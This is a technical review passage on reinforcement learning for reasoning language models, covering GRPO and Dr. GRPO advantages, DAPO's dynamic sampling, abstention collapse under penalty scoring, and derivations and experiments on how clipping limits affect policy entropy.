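In a group of sixteen, a lone success has almost four times the advantage of a success in an even split, but its group's coefficient is less than half as large. The coefficient describes how strongly the whole group pushes the model towards right answers and away from wrong ones. The advantage describes how much of that push depends on a single response, including anything accidental in it. Lone successes are common on hard prompts. At a success rate of 0.05, two thirds of mixed groups of sixteen contain exactly one success.

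Bay and Yearick go further and say that the coefficient is the length of the update. That would be true if the difference between the two average gradients always had the same length, as it does in their simplest model, where each prompt has a single adjustable number. In a large network, that length can vary. Suppose the sixteen answers had unrelated gradients of equal length. The average of eight unrelated vectors is much shorter than a single one, so the difference would be longer for a group with one success than for a group with eight. The extra length would exactly cancel the smaller coefficient, and both groups would move the model equally far.

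Real answers to the same prompt probably fall somewhere in between. Consistent differences between right and wrong answers contribute to the gradient in proportion to the coefficient, while accidental differences contribute about the same amount in every mixed group. On this view, an evenly split group is more informative mainly because it has more signal for a similar amount of noise.

Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for part of this pattern. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so its group coefficient is k(G − k)/G², the square of GRPO's. This coefficient is 0.06 for one success in sixteen and 0.25 for an even split. The hard prompt's coefficient is therefore about a quarter of the even split's under Dr. GRPO, compared with about half under GRPO.

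Bay and Yearick show that, with very large groups, Dr. GRPO on average maximises the success rate p, while GRPO maximises 2 × arcsin(√p), which is steepest near 0 and 1. GRPO therefore gives a small improvement at a success rate of 5% 2.3 times as much weight as the same improvement at 50%. In practice, groups with identical rewards reduce some of this emphasis. At a success rate of 5%, a group of eight produces on average only 54% of the update that the large-group formula predicts, compared with 93% at a success rate of 50%. Reaching 95% of the predicted update would take 69 rollouts per prompt at a success rate of 5% and 11 at 50%.

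### Dynamic sampling, step by step

*DAPO* filters unanimous groups with a procedure it calls dynamic sampling:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and freeze the current model as the old policy.
2. Sample 16 answers to each prompt and score them.
3. Discard every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, and put the other groups in a buffer.
4. If the buffer does not yet hold enough groups for a full batch, return to step 1 with new prompts.
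5. When the buffer is full, compute the advantages and make the gradient updates.

The model does not change while the buffer fills, so every group in the buffer comes from the same policy. Clipping then works as it would on an ordinary batch.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) drops groups with identical rewards from the batch without replacing them, and uses the name zero-variance filtering only for this simpler method. Ellison and colleagues describe dynamic sampling as drawing new answers to the same prompt until their rewards differ or the system reaches a cap. *DAPO*'s published algorithm moves on to new prompts instead. The choice between these two methods affects which problems the model trains on.

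### What refilling the batch changes

Refilling increases the number of informative groups behind each update. In a batch of 256 prompts with eight answers each, if 34% of the groups are mixed, as for the 0.6-billion-parameter model above, about 87 groups determine the update without refilling, compared with all 256 with it. If the groups are similar in other respects, the average of 87 is about 1.7 times as noisy as the average of 256. This is the strongest argument in *DAPO* for the method.

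*DAPO* also argues that unanimous groups shrink the gradient. These groups add zero to the sum, so removing them changes the average only if the divisor changes too. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) proves that dropping answers with zero advantage leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided the code still divides by the original number of answers. If it divides by the number that remain, the update in the example becomes 2.9 times as large. *DAPO* divides by the total number of tokens, so leaving unanimous groups in the batch would dilute the update most when their answers were long. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) makes a similar argument and adds that this dilution may make training noisier.

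A smaller gradient may not matter much by itself, because *DAPO* uses the AdamW optimiser, which divides each step by a running measure of the size of recent gradients. If unanimous groups cut every gradient to a third, AdamW would largely undo the cut, but it would not remove the extra noise from having fewer informative groups.

Replacing the discarded groups requires generating more answers. Filling the 256-prompt batch in the example takes about 750 groups, or 6,000 answers instead of 2,048. The multiplier is 1 divided by the share of mixed groups, so it grows as the model masters its training set. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training, because the longest answers dominate generation time and the system has to wait for those anyway. That makes sense if the extra prompts run alongside the original ones, but in the published algorithm a second batch starts only after the system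 has scored the first, so the system must wait for a second set of long answers. The experiments on filtering address measured training times.

Refilling changes the mix of prompts in the batch, but not the mix among the groups that have any effect. Suppose half of a training set has a success rate of 0.5 and the other half has 0.01. With groups of sixteen, nearly every group from the first half is mixed, compared with 15% from the second. After *DAPO*'s filter, hard prompts make up 13% of the batch instead of half, but they already made up 13% of the groups that had any effect before filtering.

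Redrawing the same prompt does change the balance, because every prompt stays in until it produces a mixed group. Hard prompts then make up half of the informative groups. A hard prompt takes about 108 answers on average to produce a mixed group, and most of these groups contain a single success, with an advantage of 3.87.

Stricter filters also discard some groups with mixed rewards. *ReNCE* (2026) treats the usual filter as one setting of a more general rule, which keeps a prompt only if its share of correct answers lies between two thresholds. It sets the upper threshold at 0.5, which discards any group with more right answers than wrong ones. It also permanently removes prompts on which the model succeeds more than 80% of the time. The mixed groups discarded this way had nonzero gradients. A group with 15 right answers and one wrong answer has the same coefficient as a group with one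 right and 15 wrong, and it would have strongly reduced the probability of its wrong answer. Such rules therefore choose which problems the model learns from, whereas discarding unanimous groups only skips prompts that would have had no effect in that round.

Dynamic sampling doesn't help the model learn from a prompt it never solves, because it replaces that prompt with another one. Training on other problems may still help the model solve it. The filter also leaves the advantages in a mixed group unchanged, so it extracts no additional signal from that group.

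### What a discarded group may still carry

When all responses in a group receive the same reward, only the gradient from the reward term is certain to be zero. Other terms in the training objective do not depend on the advantage, and a filter that discards the group may remove their gradients as well.

The reference penalty is the most common of these. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO it applies to every token of every answer, so it still pulls the model back towards its starting point when all sixteen answers in a group fail. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated this effect by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on 190 mathematics problems that it had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates. Training on such problems mostly restrains the model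 and teaches it very little. The penalty has no pull at the very start of training, when the policy and the reference are identical.

An entropy bonus works similarly, since it rewards uncertainty in every answer. On hard problems, where most groups contain only wrong answers, the bonus can dominate the update. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) therefore treats the ability to remove these extra terms from unanimous groups as an advantage of filtering, and it tests filtering each term separately. Filtering reduced the instability on hard problems but did not remove it, and training was most stable with no penalty or bonus.

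Some methods add terms to the advantage. *MGE-PO* (2026) adjusts each advantage using the answer's entropy and then recentres the batch. If every answer in the batch is wrong, some can still end up with a positive advantage because their adjustment is above average. A filter based only on rewards would discard groups that have a gradient, though it is doubtful that those answers should be reinforced.

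*DAPO* subtracts points from answers longer than 16,384 tokens, but its filter, as written, counts correct answers and does not compare total rewards. If sixteen answers are all correct and one is too long, the rewards differ, and the long answer would get an advantage of −3.87. The filter discards the group because every answer is correct, so the length penalty in that group does not affect training.

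### When every answer is an abstention

All responses in a group can also receive the same reward because training has taught the model to decline to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a scoring rule that some researchers recommend for reducing made-up answers. A correct answer earns +1, a wrong one loses λ points, and declining to answer earns 0. With λ = 4.5, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the model has at least an 82% chance of being right.

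If every rollout in a group abstains, all the rewards are 0 and the group's reward gradient is exactly zero. When the model answers one time in a thousand, this happens in 99.2% of groups of eight and 77% of groups of 256.

A model can reach this point on questions it is able to answer. If answering everything loses points on average, training lowers its general tendency to answer, and easy questions suffer along with hard ones because they share parameters. One might expect a reference penalty to stop this slide. Che and colleagues show why it may not. Let a be the probability of answering, v = log(a/(1 − a)) the adjustable number behind it, and v₀ that number in the reference model. Then

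reward gradient = a(1 − a) × (expected score of answering)

pull of the reference penalty = β × a(1 − a) × (v₀ − v)

where β is the penalty's coefficient. Both contain the factor a(1 − a), which approaches zero as the model stops answering. Suppose the reference model answers 88% of questions. When the answer rate has fallen to 0.1%, the penalty's pull is about one fifty-sixth of its strength at 50%, even though the model is much further from the reference.

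GRPO's normalisation worsens the problem once answers become rare. Most mixed groups then contain one answer, and the rest are abstentions. In a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Training therefore encourages answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%, instead of the intended 82%.

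It might seem that discarding the all-abstain groups would rescue the model by concentrating on the few attempts that remain. Che and colleagues prove that it does not. Since unanimous groups contribute nothing,

average update = (share of mixed groups) × (average update from a mixed group)

If one group in 125 has mixed rewards, filtering makes the average update from the reward 125 times as large, but each update requires 125 times as many generated answers. The expected effect per generated answer is unchanged. The model therefore moves towards abstention in fewer updates, but after generating about the same number of answers.

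The reference penalty does not scale up in this way, because the system applies it once per update. With groups of eight and an answer rate of 0.1%, filtering makes the penalty 125 times weaker relative to the reward. This almost removes the constraint that was meant to keep the model close to the reference. The size of the effect depends on the implementation. A system that still computed the penalty on discarded groups would weaken it less, and *DAPO* has no reference penalty.

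The evidence that the collapse happens is stronger than the evidence about how filtering affects it. In three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering questions that the model could mostly solve fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates, although the model was still right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Those runs used no filter, and Che and colleagues had chosen a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed but recovered after more than 6,000 updates.

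The result about filtering rests on the proof and on exact calculations in a simplified model. Che and colleagues tried to test dynamic sampling on real questions, but groups with differing rewards were so rare that the system reached its sampling limit from the first step. Practical systems limit how many extra prompts they try, so when such groups become rare enough, the batch never fills and training stalls.

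## Derivations linking clipping to entropy

Entropy can collapse even when a system uses both clipping and filtering. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. They clipped ratios at 0.2 and discarded groups in which every response received the same reward. Entropy still fell towards zero in every run that had no separate measure to maintain it. On average, 73% of the fall came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient updates.

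To explain this, they worked out how one small update changes entropy when no token is clipped:

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov( log π(token), advantage )

Here η is the step size, and the covariance is over the tokens the policy could choose. It is positive when likely tokens tend to have higher advantages than unlikely ones. Entropy is the average of −log π, which is smaller for likelier tokens, so moving probability towards them lowers the average.

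Suppose the policy can choose between two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.325. If only the likely token leads to a right answer, the average reward is 0.9. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the likely token then has an advantage of +0.1 and the rare one −0.9. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is 0.198. With η = 0.1, the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.0198.

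The exact change depends on the update rule. The natural policy gradient, an idealised rule common in these derivations, multiplies each token's probability by e^(η × advantage) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Under this rule, entropy falls by 0.0194, close to the prediction. If only the rare token leads to a right answer, the advantages change sign and entropy rises by 0.0201.

If the rare token keeps being rewarded, entropy rises only until the two tokens are equally likely, where it peaks at 0.69, then falls as the formerly rare token becomes the more likely one. Cui and colleagues also found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. The models' confident answers were usually correct, so most updates made the models more confident.

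A separate derivation by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, gives a precise meaning to "rare". Raising one token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, increases entropy if the token's probability is below e^(−H), where H is the current entropy, and decreases it if the probability is above that threshold. Lowering the logit has the opposite effect. In the two-token example, the threshold is 0.72. A full GRPO update also shifts the other tokens' logits, which moves the threshold but keeps the same general pattern.

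Tests of how well the covariance formula predicts entropy changes have given different results. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared successive checkpoints in 11 training runs. The formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 comparisons, with a median error of 12.7%. Jin and colleagues compared consecutive training steps and found only weak correlations. They suspect the optimiser is the cause, because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, which real training does not use. The time scale may also matter. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* made about four comparisons per run, so each probably spans many updates, which would average out much of the noise. The formula seems more reliable for predicting the trend in entropy than the change at any single step.

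### Splitting the change into three terms

Park and colleagues extended the calculation to updates with clipping. Let s be a token's excess surprise:

s = −log π(token) − H

It is positive for tokens with probability below e^(−H) and negative for tokens above it. For the natural policy gradient, their theorem is

change in entropy ≈ η × (reward term + lower-clip term − upper-clip term)

- reward term = average of A × s over all tokens
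- lower-clip term = average of |A| × s, counting only suppressed tokens below the lower limit
- upper-clip term = average of A × s, counting only reinforced tokens above the upper limit

A is the advantage. All three averages use the current policy's probabilities, and tokens outside the stated set contribute zero. The full formula also multiplies everything by how often the old policy reaches this point in a text. The reward term is the covariance formula with its minus sign absorbed into s.

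The two clipping terms follow from what clipping does to the gradient. Removing a token's gradient has the same effect as adding an equal and opposite advantage. For a suppressed token with an advantage of −0.58, this means adding +0.58, which leaves zero. Clipping therefore changes entropy in the same direction as a reward when it blocks a token's suppression, and in the same direction as a penalty when it blocks a token's reinforcement.

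| Update that clipping blocks | Effect of the update on entropy | Effect of blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing a rare token | raises | lowers |
| Suppressing a rare token | lowers | raises |
| Reinforcing a common token | lowers | raises |
| Suppressing a common token | raises | lowers |

In the earlier example, the tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If updates on other answers raise the rare token to 0.13, its ratio is 1.3, above the usual upper limit of 1.2. With an advantage of +1, a further update on this token would increase entropy by 0.13 × 1.65 × η, or about 0.22η, but clipping prevents the increase. If the rare token instead falls to 0.07, its ratio is 0.7. With an advantage of −1, a further update would reduce entropy by 0.07 × 2.41 × η, or about 0.17η, and clipping prevents the reduction.

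Compared with the same update without clipping, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, provided the tokens they block are rare. Total entropy can still fall while the lower limit is active if the reward term is negative enough.

Suppressing rare tokens may account for much of the entropy lost through wrong answers. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the top 1% of tokens contributed 70% to 99% of the positive covariance in wrong answers, compared with 5% to 18% in right ones. For one training method, ties made the set of top tokens much larger than 1%. A token in a wrong answer has a negative advantage, so it adds to the covariance when it is less likely than average. The lower clipping limit can preserve entropy by limiting the suppression of these tokens.

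### When the blocked tokens are rare

Park and colleagues prove that the blocked tokens are rare when one token, which they call the head, has nearly all the probability. Suppose the head has probability 0.99 and an update lowers it to 0.985. Its ratio is 0.995, well inside the clipping range. The combined probability of the other tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.015, so their ratios average 1.5 and many of them may pass the upper limit. If the head rises to 0.993 instead, its ratio is still inside the range. The combined probability of the other tokens falls to 0.007, so their ratios average 0.7 and many of them may pass the lower limit.

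The proof makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The policy has a separate logit for every token in every context (a tabular softmax).
- The entropy formula is first-order, so it ignores effects proportional to η² and smaller.
- The proof that blocked tokens are rare covers the situation after one update from the old policy, based on a single sampled token, and only when that token is the head.
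- The head's probability must exceed a threshold that depends on the step size, the clipping limits and the size of the vocabulary.

That last condition requires a probability of about 0.987 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and small steps. Park and colleagues found that, on grade-school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model's top token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before training and 86% after 360 steps. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the share ranged from 50% to 70% across five sets of questions.

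The theorem therefore covers most positions, but these probably contribute little of the entropy. When the top token has probability 0.99, with the same vocabulary, entropy cannot exceed about 0.18, whereas an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. The proof does not cover most of the uncertain positions, where the model might take different approaches to a problem.

The signs may still hold there, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. They depend only on whether the blocked tokens have positive excess surprise, and some blocked tokens don't. For example, if two tokens start with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the first rises to 0.73, its ratio is 1.22, so clipping blocks further reinforcement. That reinforcement would have lowered entropy, so the upper limit keeps entropy higher in this case.

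If all tokens are equally likely, each has probability e^(−H), and a small change to any token's probability has no first-order effect on entropy. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues found that the entropy of a model with random, untrained weights stayed almost constant whatever the clipping limits. The effect of clipping on entropy therefore depends on the shape of a trained model's distributions. Park and colleagues also found the predicted signs in a real network trained with AdamW, so those signs do not depend on the policy being tabular.

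### A net fall under random rewards

If rewards are assigned by coin flip, the advantage is independent of the token, so the covariance is zero and the reward term vanishes. The two clipping terms remain. They have opposite signs, and the theorem does not determine which is larger. In Park and colleagues' experiments with both clipping limits at 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect and entropy fell.

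The two-token example suggests a reason. The rare token carried more weight after rising by 30% than after falling by 30%, so blocking its reinforcement prevented an entropy gain of 0.22η, while blocking its suppression prevented a loss of only 0.17η. Rare tokens may also reach the upper limit sooner than the lower one, because a factor of 1.2 is a smaller change on a logarithmic scale than a factor of 0.8. Neither argument is a proof, since the net effect on entropy also depends on how many tokens pass each limit.

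Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derived a net fall from the upper limit alone. They began with unclipped training and calculated the second-order effect, which the covariance formula leaves out:

expected change in entropy = −c × Φ × η² + much smaller terms

The constant c is positive and depends only on the group size. Φ measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. For two tokens with probabilities β and 1 − β,

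Φ = 1 + (1 − 2β) × log( β / (1 − β) )

Φ is positive when β lies between 0.176 and 0.824, and negative outside that range. Random rewards therefore lower the entropy of a fairly even distribution and raise the entropy of a lopsided one. At 50–50, entropy is at its maximum, so any movement lowers it. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two equal and opposite updates calculated earlier changed entropy by +0.0201 and −0.0194. If each is equally likely, entropy rises by about 0.0003 on average.

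Chen and colleagues estimated Φ for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and found it negative for 358 of 500 questions. Random rewards without clipping should therefore tend to raise entropy, and entropy did rise in their experiments. This is consistent with the result of Park and colleagues, because their first-order formula omits effects of this size.

Chen and colleagues then added the upper clipping limit and proved an upper bound on the expected change in entropy. Clipping contributes a negative term to this bound, and the term grows in size with how often ratios exceed the limit and by how much. With values from their own setup, including a clipping rate of about 0.1% and groups of 16, the second-order and remainder terms could raise entropy by at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ per step, while clipping lowered the bound by 2 × 10⁻⁷. The bound is therefore negative, so expected entropy must fall.

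This result is narrower than the paper's general statement that clipping reduces entropy. The proof covers only one-token answers and leaves out the lower clipping limit. Its numerical check also assumes that ratios exceed the upper limit by about 10 on average, so a typical clipped token would have become eleven times as likely without clipping. If the average excess were 1, the same bound would no longer guarantee that entropy falls.

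In both analyses, the upper limit lowers entropy when rewards are random, and the covariance formula does not capture this effect because it ignores clipping. The analyses differ mainly on the lower limit. Park and colleagues show that it raises entropy, so clipping lowers entropy overall only when the upper limit has the larger effect. Chen and colleagues also explain what random rewards do when nothing is clipped, which the first-order theorem does not.

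### Is the clipping bias large enough to matter?

Chen and colleagues also examined whether a model trained on random rewards could learn anything from clipping, as Rulin Shao and colleagues had proposed. The upper limit lets likely tokens gain more probability than unlikely ones, so it might reinforce methods that the model already favours and that often work.

Chen and colleagues compared the unclipped surrogate objective for a single answer with the correction that upper clipping makes to it. They proved that, for answers of 4,096 tokens, groups of 16 and a clipping rate of 0.1%, the unclipped objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction. They conclude that clipping bias provides no meaningful learning signal.

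The bound is useful but does not fully support that conclusion, because it compares absolute sizes. Under random rewards, the unclipped objective is positive as often as it is negative, so its effects largely cancel over many answers, while a consistent bias accumulates. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise, always in the same direction, would equal the noise in total after about 300 independent answers, and one batch in this setup contains 2,048. The steady fall in entropy that Chen and colleagues attribute to clipping is an example of a small bias accumulating.

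Their experiments are better evidence against Shao's explanation, because some models improved under random rewards even with clipping switched off. Clipping cannot have caused those gains, though it might still contribute to gains in other runs.

### What this implies for the two limits

The derivation by Park and colleagues supports Clip-Higher, because a looser upper limit blocks fewer updates that reinforce rare tokens. It also supports the choice in *DAPO* not to loosen the lower limit.

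Park and colleagues treat the lower clipping limit as a way to raise entropy. For example, lowering ε_low from 0.2 to 0.15 raises the limit from 0.8 to 0.85, so clipping starts to block the suppression of rare tokens sooner.

When the reward term is strongly negative, loosening the upper limit may not prevent entropy collapse, because it can at best reduce the upper-clip term to zero. Tightening the lower limit adds a positive term that can offset the reward term. But the tokens this blocks come from answers that scored below average, so a tighter limit also slows the removal of real mistakes.

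Changing either limit cannot cure entropy collapse in a run with one update per batch, where clipping never takes effect.

### More entropy and better learning

A derivation can show that changing the clipping limits will raise entropy without showing that the model will learn more. This is because useful and useless rare tokens have the same effect in the formulas if their probabilities and advantages match.

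Cui and colleagues tried to connect entropy to performance by fitting a curve to their training runs:

R = −a × e^H + b

R is the test score, H is the entropy, and a and b are positive numbers fitted to each model and dataset. The score rises as entropy falls, reaching its maximum of b − a at zero entropy. The paper takes this as a reason to preserve entropy, because a run with none left can't raise its score by lowering entropy further.

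But on this curve, a model with more entropy has a lower score, so preserving entropy helps only if it moves the run onto a better curve, with a different a or b. We can't determine whether it does from any formula for the entropy change. Chen and colleagues found that scores could improve whether entropy rose or fell, and concluded that neither direction reliably causes better performance.

Park and colleagues' reasoning implies that loosening the lower clipping limit for rare tokens should reduce entropy, yet Qi and colleagues found that this change sped up learning.

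## Experiments that change the clipping range

Each clipping limit is a single number in the training configuration, so researchers can change it alone and compare the resulting runs. According to the derivations, loosening the upper limit should usually raise entropy, and loosening the lower limit should reduce it. Training runs can test both predictions and show whether the trained model solves more problems.

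### The original test of Clip-Higher

*DAPO* trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition mathematics. The policy's entropy fell quickly when both clipping limits were 0.2. Raising ε_high to 0.28 preserved more entropy and led to more varied answers.

The effect on test scores was much smaller. Accuracy on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, rose from 36% to 38%, a gain of just over half a question. Each score averages 32 attempts per question, but chance variation in the sampled answers still gives the difference between the two scores a standard error of up to 2.2 points.

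Accuracy also varies between training runs. When Park and colleagues repeated the same training three times with a 7-billion-parameter model, AIME 2024 accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so two identical runs would typically differ by about 1.5 points. *DAPO* does not report the number of runs, and it warns that minor changes in initial conditions can grow into large differences. The gain in accuracy may be due to chance. The effect on entropy is more credible because other groups have reproduced it.

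The developers also measured the two-point gain from Clip-Higher in one particular setting, after a filter that ignores truncated answers had raised the score from 30% to 36% and before they made three further changes.

They did not try to maximize entropy. In later experiments, a slow rise in entropy went with better performance, while very high entropy often came with gibberish and repetition.

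### Switching off one limit at a time

Clip-Higher raises the upper limit slightly. Park and colleagues removed the limits, one at a time, which should have a larger effect. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mathematics problems from *DAPO*, with eight answers per problem and 16 updates per batch. They used dynamic sampling but no reference penalty or entropy bonus. They did three runs with ε_low = ε_high = 0.2, three with no lower limit (ε_low = 1) and three with no upper limit (ε_high = ∞).

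Mean@32 is the average accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem, and pass@32 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in those attempts. The table gives both scores averaged over four mathematics tests, plus pass@32 on AIME 2024 alone, with standard deviations across the three runs.

| Setting | Pass@32, four tests | Mean@32, four tests | Pass@32, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
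| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 26.3 ± 4.4 |
| No lower limit | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 24.9 ± 7.0 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 38.2 ± 2.5 |

Removing the upper limit raised average pass@32 by 5 points and left average accuracy almost unchanged. The 5-point gain is about 2.3 times its standard error, and the 12-point gain on AIME 2024 is about four times its standard error. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard error, but the AIME gain is still unlikely to be noise.

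The evidence about the lower limit is weaker. When Park and colleagues removed it, both average scores fell, but pass@32 fell by only about one standard error and mean accuracy by about two.

Removing either limit also made results on MATH-500 much less consistent. The standard deviation of pass@32 was 1.2 points with both limits in place, 11.3 without the upper limit and 14.4 without the lower one. Without the upper limit, for example, two runs might have scored 92 and the third 73. The same three runs scored consistently on AIME 2024, so the cause is unclear, but the scatter is still a reason to be cautious about dropping the upper limit.

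Park and colleagues tracked entropy in a separate experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, again with three runs per setting. Entropy was higher without the upper limit and lower without the lower limit, as the theory predicts. Llama3-8B-Instruct, a model from another developer, showed the same pattern.

Even without an upper limit, entropy in the 3-billion-parameter model fell during training. This supports the earlier argument that loosening the upper limit can remove only the part of the decline that clipping causes.

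### The same update with and without each limit

Two runs with different clipping limits soon generate different answers, so they train on different data. A gap in entropy late in training shows the total effect of changing the limits, but not how much of that effect came directly from clipping.

Park and colleagues measured the direct effect of clipping by making four copies of a 3-billion-parameter model partway through a batch. Starting from saved checkpoints, they first made one ordinary update, during which every ratio started at 1 and clipping was inactive. They then copied everything that could affect the next update, including the optimiser's internal state and the order of the data. The copies made their second update with no clipping, only the lower limit, only the upper limit, or both. All four used correct rewards and were tested on the same stretches of text.

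Averaged over 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch, the changes in entropy were:

| Limit added | Other limit off | Other limit on |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | +0.00054 | +0.00064 |
| Upper | −0.00157 | −0.00148 |

The upper limit's effect was two to three times as large as the lower limit's, so the two together reduced entropy by about 0.0009 compared with no clipping. The theorem gives the direction of each effect but not their relative size. The same imbalance occurs with correct rewards, which suggests that the net fall in entropy under random rewards was not specific to them.

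A change of 0.0009 is tiny, but a run makes hundreds or thousands of updates. Their effects may not simply add up, because each update changes the distributions that the next one acts on. This experiment shows what clipping does in one step, but the full training runs are better evidence of its overall effect.

### Fifteen clipping ranges

Park and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with 15 combinations of clipping limits, setting ε_high to 0.2, 0.25 or 0.3 and ε_low to one of five values from 0.1 to 0.3. Both limits affected entropy, so an engineer can adjust entropy with either one.

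A small change in ε_low can make training unstable. Entropy grew explosively at ε_low = 0.1 for all three values of ε_high, but not at ε_low = 0.15. These settings correspond to lower limits on the ratio of 0.9 and 0.85. The threshold probably depends on the model, learning rate and number of updates per batch.

Across the 15 settings, higher entropy correlated with higher pass@32 on four measures of correlation, while mean@32 showed no clear trend. The two scores can differ because mean@32 averages accuracy over 32 attempts, whereas pass@32 counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 attempts succeeds. Suppose a test has two problems. A policy that always solves the first and never solves the second scores 50% on both measures. A policy that solves each problem half the time also has a mean accuracy of 50%, but its pass@32 is close to 100% because it will almost certainly solve both problems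 at least once in 32 attempts.

More varied sampling can therefore raise pass@32 without making any single answer more likely to be right. This is more useful to someone who can check many answers and keep a correct one than to someone who asks once.

### Which models gain from a higher upper limit

Researchers often copy the setting of 0.28 from *DAPO*, although the best value may depend on the model. In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The developer had already trained the aligned versions further after pretraining. They sampled eight answers to each of 128 problems per batch and tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks.

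Raising ε_high from 0.2 to 0.28 barely changed entropy in the base models and made their scores worse. In the aligned models, it slowed the fall in entropy and improved accuracy.

Liu and colleagues suggest that base models gain little because clipping rarely affects them (at a rate of about 0.3%) and because they are less able to find good alternative solutions. The low clipping rate is a doubtful explanation, because Chen and colleagues found that clipping clearly affected entropy at a rate of about 0.1%, and they note that the rate is usually below 1% in GRPO training. The difficulty of finding alternatives is a more plausible explanation, since giving rare tokens more room to grow helps only if some of them lead to correct solutions.

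*DAPO* reported a gain for a base model, which may conflict with this result, but that model was much larger and its two-point gain was small enough to be chance. Park and colleagues found that removing the upper limit raised pass@32 for a 7-billion-parameter model. That model had already had instruction training, which fits the pattern that Liu and colleagues found.

Among aligned models, the best upper limit also differed by size. The 4-billion-parameter model improved steadily as ε_high rose from 0.2 to 0.32, the highest value tested, while the 8-billion-parameter model did best at 0.28. Liu and colleagues say there appears to be a "scaling law" for the small model, but that term overstates a trend seen in one model over a narrow range. Two sizes are also too few to show that smaller models generally do better with looser limits.

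The gains also come from a narrow range of scores, since ordinary training raised the aligned models' accuracy by only about 2%. The shaded bands around the published curves show how much each smoothed curve oscillates during training, not how much the result would change in a repeated run.

Liu and colleagues also found that, at an upper limit of 1.2, clipping often affected connecting words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can start a new line of reasoning. At 1.28 it affected fewer tokens, mostly common words and punctuation such as "is", "the" and commas. This gives some support to the idea in *DAPO* that the tighter limit holds back exploration. But a connecting word can introduce a bad argument as easily as a good one, and counting clipped words does not show which of them would have helped.

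### A long run with several safeguards

Most clipping experiments are short, but in the NVIDIA report *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. The model had already learned to write out its reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They set ε_low to 0.2 and ε_high to 0.4, made four updates per batch, and combined Clip-Higher with dynamic sampling and a small reference penalty (coefficient 0.0001).

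Average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from better formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets and lost marks even on easy problems.

These totals do not isolate Clip-Higher's contribution, because all three techniques were active together and no matching long run left one out. The training also had eight stages, between which the team added instruction-following data, penalised answers that failed to end properly, doubled the number of answers per prompt and later raised the maximum answer length. Any of these changes could have produced part of the gain.

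The combination was also not enough to keep training stable. Near the end of the first stage, validation scores became unstable and fell, although all three techniques, including Clip-Higher and dynamic sampling, were in use. When the team simply continued that stage, performance on a coding test dropped sharply. Training recovered after they reset the reference model to a recent version of the policy and cleared the optimiser's internal state. They did both at once, so it is unclear which one helped.

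The report's smaller ablations are more informative about clipping. Raising ε_high to 0.4 reduced entropy collapse and gave the best validation scores. Lowering ε_low from 0.2 to 0.1 also raised entropy, as the theory predicts, but gave worse scores. In another comparison, Clip-Higher, the reference penalty and an adaptive entropy bonus each reduced entropy collapse to some degree, so Clip-Higher is not essential for preserving entropy.

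*Scaling Up RL* keeps the reference penalty that *DAPO* removed. It argues that a model that already reasons well has more to lose by drifting than a base model does. The penalty can eventually dominate the objective and stop progress, so *Scaling Up RL* resets the reference model several times.

### Training on coin flips

With correct rewards, entropy changes partly because the model is learning which answers are right. Coin-flip rewards remove that cause, so a steady change in entropy must come from clipping or from the small second-order effects of noisy updates.

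Park and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on grade-school mathematics, with three runs per setting. Tightening the upper limit lowered entropy, and tightening the lower limit raised it. With the upper limit removed and ε_low at 0.2, entropy rose during training. Entropy had fallen at the same setting when rewards were correct, which is good evidence that the correct rewards caused that fall.

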